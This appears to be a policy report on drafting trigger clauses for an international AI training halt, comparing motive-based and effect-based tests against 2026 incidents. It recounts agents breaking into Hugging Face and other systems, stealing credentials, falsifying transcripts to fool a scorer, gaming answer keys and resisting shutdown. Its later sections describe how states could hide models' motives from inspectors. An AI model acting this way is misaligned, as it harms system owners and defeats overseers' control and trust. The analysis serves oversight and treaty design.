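An AI agent that searches for cryptocurrency with other people's credentials is close to what the signatories of a halt agreement would fear. But Mythos 5 sought the money to get a phone number, an email address, a PyPI account and finally the flag, each needed for the next, and Anthropic had assigned the flag in writing. On Anthropic's findings, the money was an instrumental goal in service of an assigned one, so the motive clause as redrafted in the last section would not halt training.

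The evidence for this finding is fairly good. Mythos 5 stopped looking for money once it had obtained an email address another way, and it did not try to copy itself or hide what it had done. The research model's behaviour also supports the finding. Anthropic reran it from soon after its target went down, with instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty. It gave up within four turns every time, whereas an agent that wanted access for its own purposes would have had a reason to continue.

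But most of Anthropic's experiments tested what the models knew about their situation, with edits about whether systems were real, whether access was permitted and whether the model could stop. None of the edits made capturing the flag certain, which Ward and colleagues' test of intention requires. An investigator could rerun Mythos 5 with a message saying that it had already captured the flag, and see whether it still looked for money.

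A harder problem is the one the last section raised with the coding agent that wanted its grader's approval. Capturing the flag both completes the task and earns a high score, so a model that cared only about the score would have done everything that Mythos 5 did. Under the redrafted clause, the outcome depends on which motive the model had, because Anthropic told it to capture the flag but did not tell it to seek a score for its own sake.

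Mythos 5's training record gives some reason to take this seriously. Anthropic's classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of its training episodes for mild biased reasoning, and in 15.5% of those the model was guessing at the answer key. In one, it worked out that the correct answer was 7 but answered 6 because it thought the key probably had 6. Anthropic also trained a version of an earlier model on exercises that rewarded cheating, and that version became strongly motivated to get high scores. In 38% of runs, it attacked a simulated Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. Anthropic's ordinary models never did. This is evidence that training can produce such a goal, but not that Mythos 5 had it during the incident.

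To separate the two goals, an investigator would need a situation in which they lead to different behaviour, such as a rerun in which the model learns that the scoring system has failed and nobody will record the result. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a case where this kind of experiment worked. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to make a small change to a program full of existing errors, and in 13% of runs it found a way around the instruction to fix them. The investigators suspected laziness. When they reduced the number of errors, the workarounds became steadily rarer, as expected if the model was lazy. They then gave the model a chance to hide what it had done by choosing a narrow review, and it did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they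 acknowledged that the model might have recognised the test.

Nobody had told Kimi K2 Thinking to avoid work, so avoiding it was arguably a goal of the model's own, though a mundane one. Evidence of more alarming motives has tended to weaken under investigation. Some models disabled their shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. A developer accused under a motive clause will cite cases like this one, and the defence will be reasonable until investigators have ruled out similar confusion about instructions.

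### What each grade of fault would have decided

The drafters of a halt agreement could use the grades of fault in criminal law instead of testing whether an AI has goals of its own. The table applies these grades to the four incidents, where the fault concerns entering other people's systems without permission. It assumes that the treaty requires fault to be probable rather than certain.

| The clause requires that the agent | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 | Early Opus 4.6 |
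|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursued a final goal of its own | No halt, unless it was after the score | No halt | No halt | No halt |
| Knew it lacked permission | Disputed | No halt | Disputed | No halt |
| Consciously ran the risk | Halt | Disputed | Probably no halt | Disputed |
| Should have noticed | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt |

Recklessness in criminal law requires awareness of the risk, which makes it narrower than Anthropic's use of the word. Mythos 5 meets that requirement best, since it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be wrong and, in most of its answers at about the time it committed to the plan, acknowledged that its actions might have real effects. A lawyer might also call it wilfully blind, and so argue that it acted knowingly, because it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. The research model ran such tests but drew the wrong conclusion, as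 it did again in 75% of replays. Opus 4.7 looks negligent, since it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns. Early Opus 4.6 briefly wondered whether it was attacking strangers and carried on.

Whether Opus 4.7 *knew* that it lacked permission depends on what knowledge means. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) says that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, prosecutors must be ready to prove that defendants were aware of the facts that made their access unauthorised. Opus 4.7 was arguably aware of those facts. It knew that the company was real, and when asked, it could not name anyone who had given permission, but it had not concluded that its access was unauthorised. A treaty that adopted a knowledge standard should specify whether awareness of the facts is enough.

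The lawyers Johnson interviewed mostly discussed the companies, and they disagreed. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not bring a charge under the present statute, because no one at the AI companies had directed their agents to hack anyone. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least knowing. His argument concerns the developer's fault, which a treaty should address in its penalties.

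The July and September accounts differ on recklessness. A clause requiring recklessness would not have halted training on 30 July but probably would have on 9 September, even though the transcripts in evidence were the same. The own-goal test gave the same answer on both dates. That stability is an advantage for the motive clause, but Anthropic had tested the own-goal question less.

It is also doubtful that recklessness of this kind should stop training everywhere. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave certain exercises that reward a model for accepting failure out of Mythos 5's training. A version trained on a wider set of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A developer could argue that a known fault with a known remedy does not justify a halt. However, Anthropic's tests before release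 had not shown that the fault was this severe, and the company never found a single root cause.

### METR's work on motive

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, took a different approach to motive in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down.

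Motive here meant whether agents *might* attempt harmful actions. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents are good evidence of a disposition across many agents, which a government should want when deciding how worried to be. But they do not establish why a particular agent made a particular acquisition, as a motive clause requires. An agent that fakes a result to finish its assigned task counts towards METR's conclusion but would not trigger the clause.

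METR also acknowledged how much its access depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that outsiders investigate such incidents by running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The aim was to find what motives drove an agent and how training had produced them. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, so a halt that waited for one would begin long after the acquisition.

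Anthropic has agreed to an investigation of this kind, with METR given access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. By early December, METR had published no findings on the Claude incidents. An earlier METR publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's own document. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For now, the only detailed account of why the Claude models acted as they did comes from Anthropic, which trained them.

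## Write the effect test: thresholds, exceptions and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data, and ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind its live service. The specimen effect clause would have let training continue, because it requires more than 50. Lowering the threshold would not be enough to fix the clause, because the drafter also has to choose which effects count, how to add them up, how to tie them to an AI agent and whose permission excuses them.

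### What OpenAI's agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

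OpenAI listed the effects in a technical report on 26 August. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on the 41 servers and took full control of at least one. They gained administrator access to a cluster (a group of servers managed as one system) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Agents carried on inside OpenAI's own network, where on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets.

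For a week after the attack ended, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents had carried it out. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by autonomous AI agents running on an unknown model. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and on 20 July staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because its intruder had used them. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

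### Which effects count, and in what unit

Control of computer systems is the easiest effect to define because it has recognised levels, such as being able to read data, run commands or act as administrator. Administrator access matters most if the halt is meant to keep people able to stop an agent, because administrators can create accounts, change settings and lock other people out.

It makes more sense to treat a credential as control of whatever it opens than to count credentials. On 10 July, during the Hugging Face attack, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that somebody had left exposed online. On 13 July agents stole a single key that let them make themselves administrators of OpenAI's internal software store, the service from which its agents install programs. A limit on the number of credentials would wrongly treat the 14 user accounts as the bigger acquisition.

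Money and computing power have natural units of measurement, but a drafter has to decide whose computing power counts. OpenAI had given each agent a computing budget for its own test question, and many agents used theirs on joint projects. A rule about servers taken from outsiders would not cover this. Extending the rule to diverted budgets would require someone to judge whether an agent was still working on its task, which is close to judging its motive. A simpler rule would count only computing power that nobody had assigned to any of the agents.

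The limit on running copies should depend on where they run. Developers start tens of thousands of copies of a model for an ordinary test, so no sensible limit on the total would separate a dangerous number from a normal one. But even a single copy on a machine where no person put it is alarming, so the limit on those copies should be zero. Fortune (2026) pointed out that in July OpenAI could still identify the model and control its access, and that a model nobody could find or shut off would be a different and harder problem.

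The specimen clause also refers to "an AI agent", in the singular. The 41 servers resulted from many agents' work, so OpenAI could have argued that no single agent had crossed any limit. The clause should add up what several agents acquire, but only if they shared access or information, as those in July did. Counting everything that one developer's agents acquire could put a large developer over the limit through unrelated small slips. If a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a month, and one task in 100,000 ends with an unapproved rented server, that makes 100 servers a month, twice the specimen limit.

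Establishing a count also takes time. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned "several internal clusters", and the figure of 41 servers came out six weeks after the attack. If the treaty required a final count, a halt would have to wait for the forensic work. Proof that the agents acquired at least the threshold amount should be enough.

### Where to put the threshold

Lowering the limit from 50 servers to 40 would produce a clause that fits the July incident and perhaps no other. The number of servers also wasn't the most worrying fact about that incident, because one server that controls a cluster matters more than 41 that only process data.

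A short list of kinds of access with a limit of zero, modeled on the chemical weapons treaty, would work better. Administrator control is the obvious first entry, but the limit should apply only to systems other than the one assigned to the agent. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent made itself administrator of its own test machine and changed it. Few governments would stop frontier training over that.

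A lower threshold would also have caught trivial cases this year. If using one stranger's credential were enough to trigger the halt, it would have begun on 13 May, when an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file that OpenAI had accidentally left out of its task.

### Tying the effect to an AI agent

An effect clause doesn't require proof of why the agent acted, but someone still has to show that an agent caused the effect and that no person was directing it. Hugging Face answered the first question quickly. It had a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions, and by 16 July it was confident that AI agents had driven the attack from beginning to end. Under a halt that binds every party, it may not matter whose agents they were.

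Hugging Face could not establish the second part, that nobody had ordered the attack, because only OpenAI's records could show this. Its disclosure considered whether "the attacker" had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one, which is how one would describe a human criminal using AI as a tool.

Humans cause the same effects with the same tools. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes one operator who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. It pairs the case with a China-linked campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, that used Claude against about 30 targets. If effects caused by humans triggered the treaty, any criminal with a capable agent could stop frontier training in every signatory state. A state falling behind in AI might even arrange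 such an attack.

So the clause needs an exclusion for acquisitions that a person directed. Applying it would still involve judging intent, but the evidence would be a person's orders, which often leave a record. Developers would seldom abuse the exclusion, because a company that claims to have directed a break-in is confessing to a crime. The exclusion must refer to the particular acquisition, because OpenAI told its agents to hack the test software, and a broader exclusion could therefore cover the Hugging Face attack as well.

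The treaty must also specify what happens while nobody knows whether a human was behind an attack, as between 16 and 20 July. Presuming a human attacker would let a developer avoid a halt by keeping quiet, while presuming that no human was involved would let an anonymous criminal trigger one. Requiring every developer to search its own logs by a short deadline would reduce this problem, but only if the developers search honestly.

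### Permission, and other defences that ignore motive

The words "whatever its reason" rule out defences based on what the agent wanted or believed, but still allow defences based on outside facts. For example, a driver on a restricted street can't plead that the errand was urgent, but can show a permit.

The specimen clause excuses an acquisition if the agent's principal allowed it, but in July the principal was OpenAI, which had no right to grant access to Hugging Face's servers. The clause should instead require permission from whoever is entitled to grant the access. The delivery company can give that permission for its 100 rented servers, because it pays for them and the cloud provider has already agreed to rent them out.

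Permission should also have to come from a human. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

The permission must name the systems it covers, or the exception for security testing will defeat the rule. Companies routinely pay testers to break into their computers, and an agent doing this under contract should not trigger a halt to anyone's training. But in a test that Irregular ran for OpenAI, a configuration mistake gave the models internet access, as in the Claude incidents. Permission to attack a test target does not cover other systems the model can reach from it.

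An exception for honest mistakes would turn the clause back into a motive test. To apply it to the agent that misread its limit of ten servers, an investigator would have to find out what the agent believed. A drafter who wants to spare that agent should set a higher limit instead.

### A redrafted clause, tested day by day

With these choices made, the effect clause might read:

> Each Party shall suspend covered training and stop running the agents concerned if AI agents, alone or by sharing access or information, have done any of the following without permission recorded beforehand by a person entitled to grant it: (a) gained administrator control of a computer system other than the one assigned to them, or a credential that gives such control; (b) run a copy of an AI model on a machine where no person had placed one; or (c) obtained money or computing time worth more than $100,000. This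 applies whatever the agents' reasons, but not if a person directed the acquisition.

The $100,000 threshold is as arbitrary as the 50-server limit was. The duty to stop running the agents is new. It is included because the July attack took place during a test of existing models, and a pause in training alone would not have stopped that test.

The table applies four thresholds to OpenAI's published chronology. The second is the one in the redrafted clause, and the fourth is the specimen.

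| Threshold | Agents crossed it | Someone could have invoked it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access that the developer had blocked | 26 May | Late May |
| Administrator control of any system beyond the agent's own | 26 June | 5 July |
| Administrator control of an outsider's system | 9 July | 20 July |
| Control of more than 50 servers | Never | Never |

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Stopping frontier training everywhere at that point would have seemed far too drastic, since nothing had yet gone badly wrong outside the company.

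The redrafted clause does better. On 26 June agents made themselves administrators of the internal software store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym but decided not to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. On 5 July responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and began repairs, and on 7 July the cybersecurity tests resumed. A halt on 5 July would have come six days before any Hugging Face server ran the agents' code.

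It would also have required OpenAI to recognise and disclose what it had found. According to its report, the responsible leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Governments would have had to accept that a broken internal service, with no outside victim, was reason enough to stop their own laboratories. Many would have called it a false halt until they saw what happened the following week.

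The third threshold avoids that argument because it is met only once there is an outside victim. The first victim was a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, which the agents took over on 9 July. But the trigger then depends on the victim and the developer finding each other, which took until 20 July, after Hugging Face had already ended the attack on its own systems.

### What the motive clause would have made of it

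The motive clause applies if the agents acted at least partly for a final goal that no person had given them in a recorded instruction. OpenAI's technical report calls their actions "a byproduct" of trying to solve the test. On that account, the goal was assigned, so the clause does not apply and training continues. OpenAI's first statement, OpenAI (2026), similarly described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test.

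Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they had no need to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main motive. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

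If the agents wanted to solve the test, they shared OpenAI's goal. If they wanted to pass it by deceiving the scorer, they resemble the coding agent that sought its grader's approval for faulty work, and the motive clause halts training. The second reading seems better, because the agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that other routes would fail. A developer's lawyers would still have many arguments for the first.

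Some agents also seem to have pursued a goal further from anything OpenAI had assigned. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". Some ruined their own chances in the test to run experiments for the others. No person had asked them to serve a collective. OpenAI suspects that the habit grew out of training in which agents rightly cooperate, so one could say the agents were confused about who their colleagues were.

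The motive clause would probably have halted training too, but much later. OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, even though the outside investigators had worked on its premises with unusual access. The investigators' classification of motives was still rough. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and had no time to check closely how it had classified the 100 agents.

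### Harm without motive, and lost control without power-seeking

The simplest argument for an effect test is that an attack does the same damage whatever its motive. Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers and replace its credentials whether its intruders wanted power or a good test score. OpenAI's response fits this argument, since its staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, before anyone had explained the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later paused some of its training for that long. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold in late August.

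A deeper argument is that people could lose control to AI systems that seek no power. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that an AI system can do exactly what people intend and still erode their capacity to direct their own future, because it also shapes what they intend. In their simulations, a truthful and non-coercive system could drastically change people's goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences on them. The simulations are very simple, so they show that this can happen but not how likely it is. Mitelut and colleagues add that power-seeking may be useful for some tasks, and propose judging whether it is harmful by how much it reduces human agency.

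If they are right, a motive test looks for the wrong thing, since there may be no motive to gain power. But their argument also counts against the redrafted effect clause. People who come to rely on an AI adviser for every decision have lost control even if the adviser never acquires a server, a password or a dollar, so a trigger that counts acquisitions would not apply.

Their argument does support a threshold that measures people's control directly, for example by testing whether a developer can stop every copy of the agents involved within 24 hours of an alert. OpenAI could not do this in July. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but they then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. This threshold would have been crossed on 20 July, and it is much more clearly connected to the danger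 than a threshold based on the number of servers. However, it would not detect the slow erosion that worries Mitelut and colleagues.

### Useful work, and a trigger that comes late

An effect clause also penalises useful work. The delivery company's diligent agent is a mild example, and testing is a more serious one. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with safeguards off to learn what its models could do in the wrong hands. If an escape during such a test stops the whole industry, every laboratory has a reason to run fewer tests or to use models too weak to escape. The permission defence protects a test that stays within its limits, but the most useful tests have outcomes nobody can predict. A treaty could weaken this deterrent by requiring only a local stop when an escape reaches no outsider, though in this case that would have postponed the general halt from 5 July to 20 July.

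The opposite complaint is that the clause applies too late, because failed attempts do not count. Most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, according to Fortune (2026). Once the agents succeeded, they went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Inside OpenAI on 19 July, they were reading the 956 secrets within three hours of the first alert. No committee of states will meet that quickly, so a trigger based on completed effects can stop the next model but probably not the agents that set it off.

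OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson for its internal rules. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company admitted some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It now plans escalation triggers that include *attempts* to get around a boundary, as well as unauthorised coordination between agents. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Both rules are objective because they don't depend on what the agent wanted, and a treaty could adopt them for stopping the agents themselves. It is much harder to justify letting an attempt trigger a halt in every state, given that the first attempt in OpenAI's chronology, on 8 May, came from an agent that was trying to fill in a spreadsheet and could not open the links.

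## Check what rival states can verify

In the Hugging Face case, the redrafted effect clause would have required a halt on 5 July, but no other government could have known this, because only OpenAI had the records of its internal software store. Outsiders had records only from 9 July, when the agents took over an application at Modal.

To check a rival on any element of either clause, a state needs evidence from someone who may have strong reasons to withhold it, edit it or lie about it.

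### Who holds the evidence

An agent that breaks into a company's servers leaves entries in that company's logs. If it rents computing power, a cloud provider bills somebody, and if it moves money, a bank or payment firm records the transfer. These companies usually want to find the culprit. A rival state can also compare their records, which makes forgery harder.

The developer holds almost all the evidence of motive: transcripts, chain of thought, training records and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. A competitor could learn from the training records how to build another model, and could train its own model on the chain of thought. If armed forces or intelligence services use the model, all of this evidence is also a military secret.

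| Clause | Element | Evidence | Holder | Could a rival obtain and trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Agents took an outsider's system, money or computing time | Server logs, invoices, payment records | Victims, cloud providers, payment firms | Usually, by comparing several holders |
| Effect | Agents took over one of the developer's own systems | Internal logs | Developer | Only if the developer cooperates |
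| Effect | Nobody entitled to do so gave permission | Access records | The system's owner | Yes, if the owner is independent of the developer |
| Effect | No person directed the acquisition | Orders, staff messages | Developer or another operator | Rarely |
| Both | AI agents did it | Speed and pattern of the actions, transcripts | Victim and developer | Often, though not whose agents they were |
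| Motive | The principal had not permitted it | Recorded instructions | Principal | Only if an outsider holds a copy made beforehand |
| Motive | The agent was pursuing a further goal | Chain of thought, reruns, weights | Developer | Not without access that rivals do not give |
| Motive | No person had given it that goal | The complete instructions | Developer and principal | Only if an outsider holds a copy made beforehand |

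The effect clause therefore also depends on the developer, mainly to show that no person directed the acquisition. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability for AI agents, proposes tying an agent's actions to a human owner by having agents act through an "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run, and that can hold property and make contracts. A cloud provider could then look up who owned the agent renting its servers. Registration would help with the delivery company's agent, which rented openly, but less with agents like those in July, which used stolen credentials.

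Even governments regulating their own companies start from evidence the companies provide. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how California's frontier AI law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the claims. California can do this because the companies operate under American law, but Beijing has no comparable authority over them.

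### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best outside check of an AI agent's motives so far. The three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the chain of thought intact, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

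OpenAI set the terms, choosing the dates to examine and adding one of the seven questions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, both of which an inspector would want to know before deciding that a goal was the agents' own. The researchers also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, so they could not do the kind of reruns that Anthropic used on its Claude models.

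OpenAI could also redact anything in the published report that was not already public. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property. The researchers could say whether they thought a redaction was important, and they reported that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except in the places they marked. They also admitted to weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

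The researchers needed all three visits to get nearly complete records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and found 15 that concerned Hugging Face, but they could find only three of the transcripts in which agents had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, which raised the coverage to a little over 90%. The researchers considered OpenAI very forthcoming throughout, so even an honest host can initially leave out most of the relevant records.

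The agents also falsified some records. They worked out how to run one command while the transcript recorded another, in order to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain such substitutions. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI itself destroyed other records, with no apparent intent to hide anything, when it replaced the compromised software store on 6 July and erased the messages agents had left there.

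### If the host were a rival government

Much of that investigation relied on OpenAI's assurances that the transcripts were unredacted and that the researchers were missing no critical step between 26 June and 6 July. A Chinese or American inspector would have little reason to believe the same assurances from the other country's government.

Only the outsiders' evidence would remain, such as Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 actions and whatever the agents left on other people's machines. Some of it even shows what the agents knew. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and labelled it "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The false label suggests the agent expected people to object. An inspector could use the label under a clause that depends on whether an agent knew it lacked permission. It would be of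 almost no use under the own-goal test, because an agent trying to fool a scorer and one seeking servers for itself would both have reason to hide the change.

An inspector could also use the victim's log to check whether the host had withheld transcripts. The inspector would pick logged actions at random and ask for the transcript in which an agent took each one. The researchers ran the same kind of check, using the message board instead of an outsider's log. If the host has withheld the transcripts for 10% of the actions, a sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including none of them (0.9^50). If it has withheld 1%, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of finding a missing transcript.

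A gap would not prove cheating, however. Most of OpenAI's transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because test machines had reset. A government that deleted the 1% of records that revealed a motive could also blame a machine reset. The check also covers only actions that reached the victim, so it would miss any plans that never left the developer's network.

### How to evade a motive test

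A state could try to evade the motive clause by handing over genuine transcripts but leaving out the damaging ones. It could also encrypt or delete the model after an incident, claiming to do so for safety, and so prevent reruns. OpenAI's decision to lock its model away was a reasonable response to an attack, so a less honest host could do the same without arousing much suspicion.

A state could use training to hide a model's motives before any incident occurs. In July the agents worked hard to falsify their recorded actions but made no apparent effort to falsify their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so the agents had not learned to worry about who read it. A state could do the opposite and penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentioned a forbidden goal. An inspector who later read the model's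 transcripts would find no mention of the goal, and could learn why only from the training records.

The easiest way to evade the motive clause takes no technical skill. A ministry could write into every agent's standing orders that it should "secure whatever resources may be useful for later work". Because a person would have given the agent that goal in an instruction recorded beforehand, the clause would hardly ever apply. A drafter can partly prevent this by counting only instructions that name a particular task.

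### How to evade an effect test

Under the effect clause, a state could claim that a person directed the acquisition. Few companies would confess to a crime this way, but intelligence services routinely break into foreign computers, and a government might rather admit to espionage than halt work in its own laboratories. It could even admit this to the treaty's inspectors in confidence. To prevent false claims, the treaty could accept a claim of human direction only if the state had lodged a sealed copy of the order with a neutral body before the acquisition.

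Evasion is easier within a state's own borders. A government could pass a law letting a ministry grant access to every computer in the country, then record a standing permission for its agents. It could also stop victims from disclosing intrusions, which would deprive rival states of independent evidence. Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after it locked the agents out, but a state-owned cloud company or a defence contractor might not be free to publish one.

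A state could also deny that the agent was its own. Attacks can come through rented or hijacked servers in other countries, as they did through Modal's customer in July. If the agent runs on a freely downloadable model, identifying the model would do little to show who ran it. Denial would not prevent the general halt, but it would let the guilty state keep running agents that the clause requires it to stop.

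These lies are riskier than lies about motive because someone else's records may contradict them. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and would settle for making cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance becomes the rational choice. The effect test comes much closer to that standard than the motive test does. How close it needs to come depends on what a state expects to gain from cheating. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. The prospect of that power also makes cheating more tempting.

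### False accusations

The accusing state may be lying, because a state that is behind in AI gains from a halt that stops everyone, and any state might want an inspection so it can see another state's secrets.

Under the effect clause, an accuser could forge a victim's logs, which are only text. It could stage a more convincing incident by running a freely downloadable model against one of its own companies and hiding that a person had directed it. The break-in would be real, and the evidence of human direction would be in the accuser's own files. An accuser could also hide instructions on a web page to lure a rival's agent into a break-in, so the effect clause should treat such instructions as a person's direction.

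A false accusation about motive is harder to answer than one about effect. The accused state can clear itself only by opening its AI's transcripts and perhaps its weights, which may be what the accuser wanted. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that accusations of AI theft already trouble relations between the two countries. If the accused has the burden of proof, rivals can use the motive clause for espionage. If the accuser has it, the clause will almost never apply, because the accuser cannot get the evidence.

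An effect clause can include better safeguards. It could require the accuser to hand over its raw logs, along with matching records from at least one holder outside its control, such as a foreign cloud provider. The two states would also need somewhere to compare these records. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body with technical and industry representatives, whose work would include consultation and review after an incident. The notification system that Lim and Kok describe would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, so it might not cover a break-in confined to a developer's own network. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) reports that the two governments were still pursuing the emergency channel in late November.

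### What the verification proposals would check

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would check whether states had obeyed a halt, but would do much less to establish whether the trigger had been met. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty explains that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the treaty controls chips instead. Most AI chips pass through a few companies: Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC uses. States would gather large groups of chips into monitored sites.

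*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could then check what the chips were doing. One method is compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm jobs that used 7 million of them, they only need to check whether a forbidden training run would fit into the remaining 200,000. Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still answer users' questions but cannot exchange data fast enough to train a large model together.

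This kind of accounting would verify one part of the effect clause. It would reveal computing time that agents had diverted inside a monitored data centre, because those hours would match no declared job. It would not detect a stolen password. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely watched data centre so that inspectors know about every running copy. If that worked, it would help verify the part of the clause about copies in places where no person had put them.

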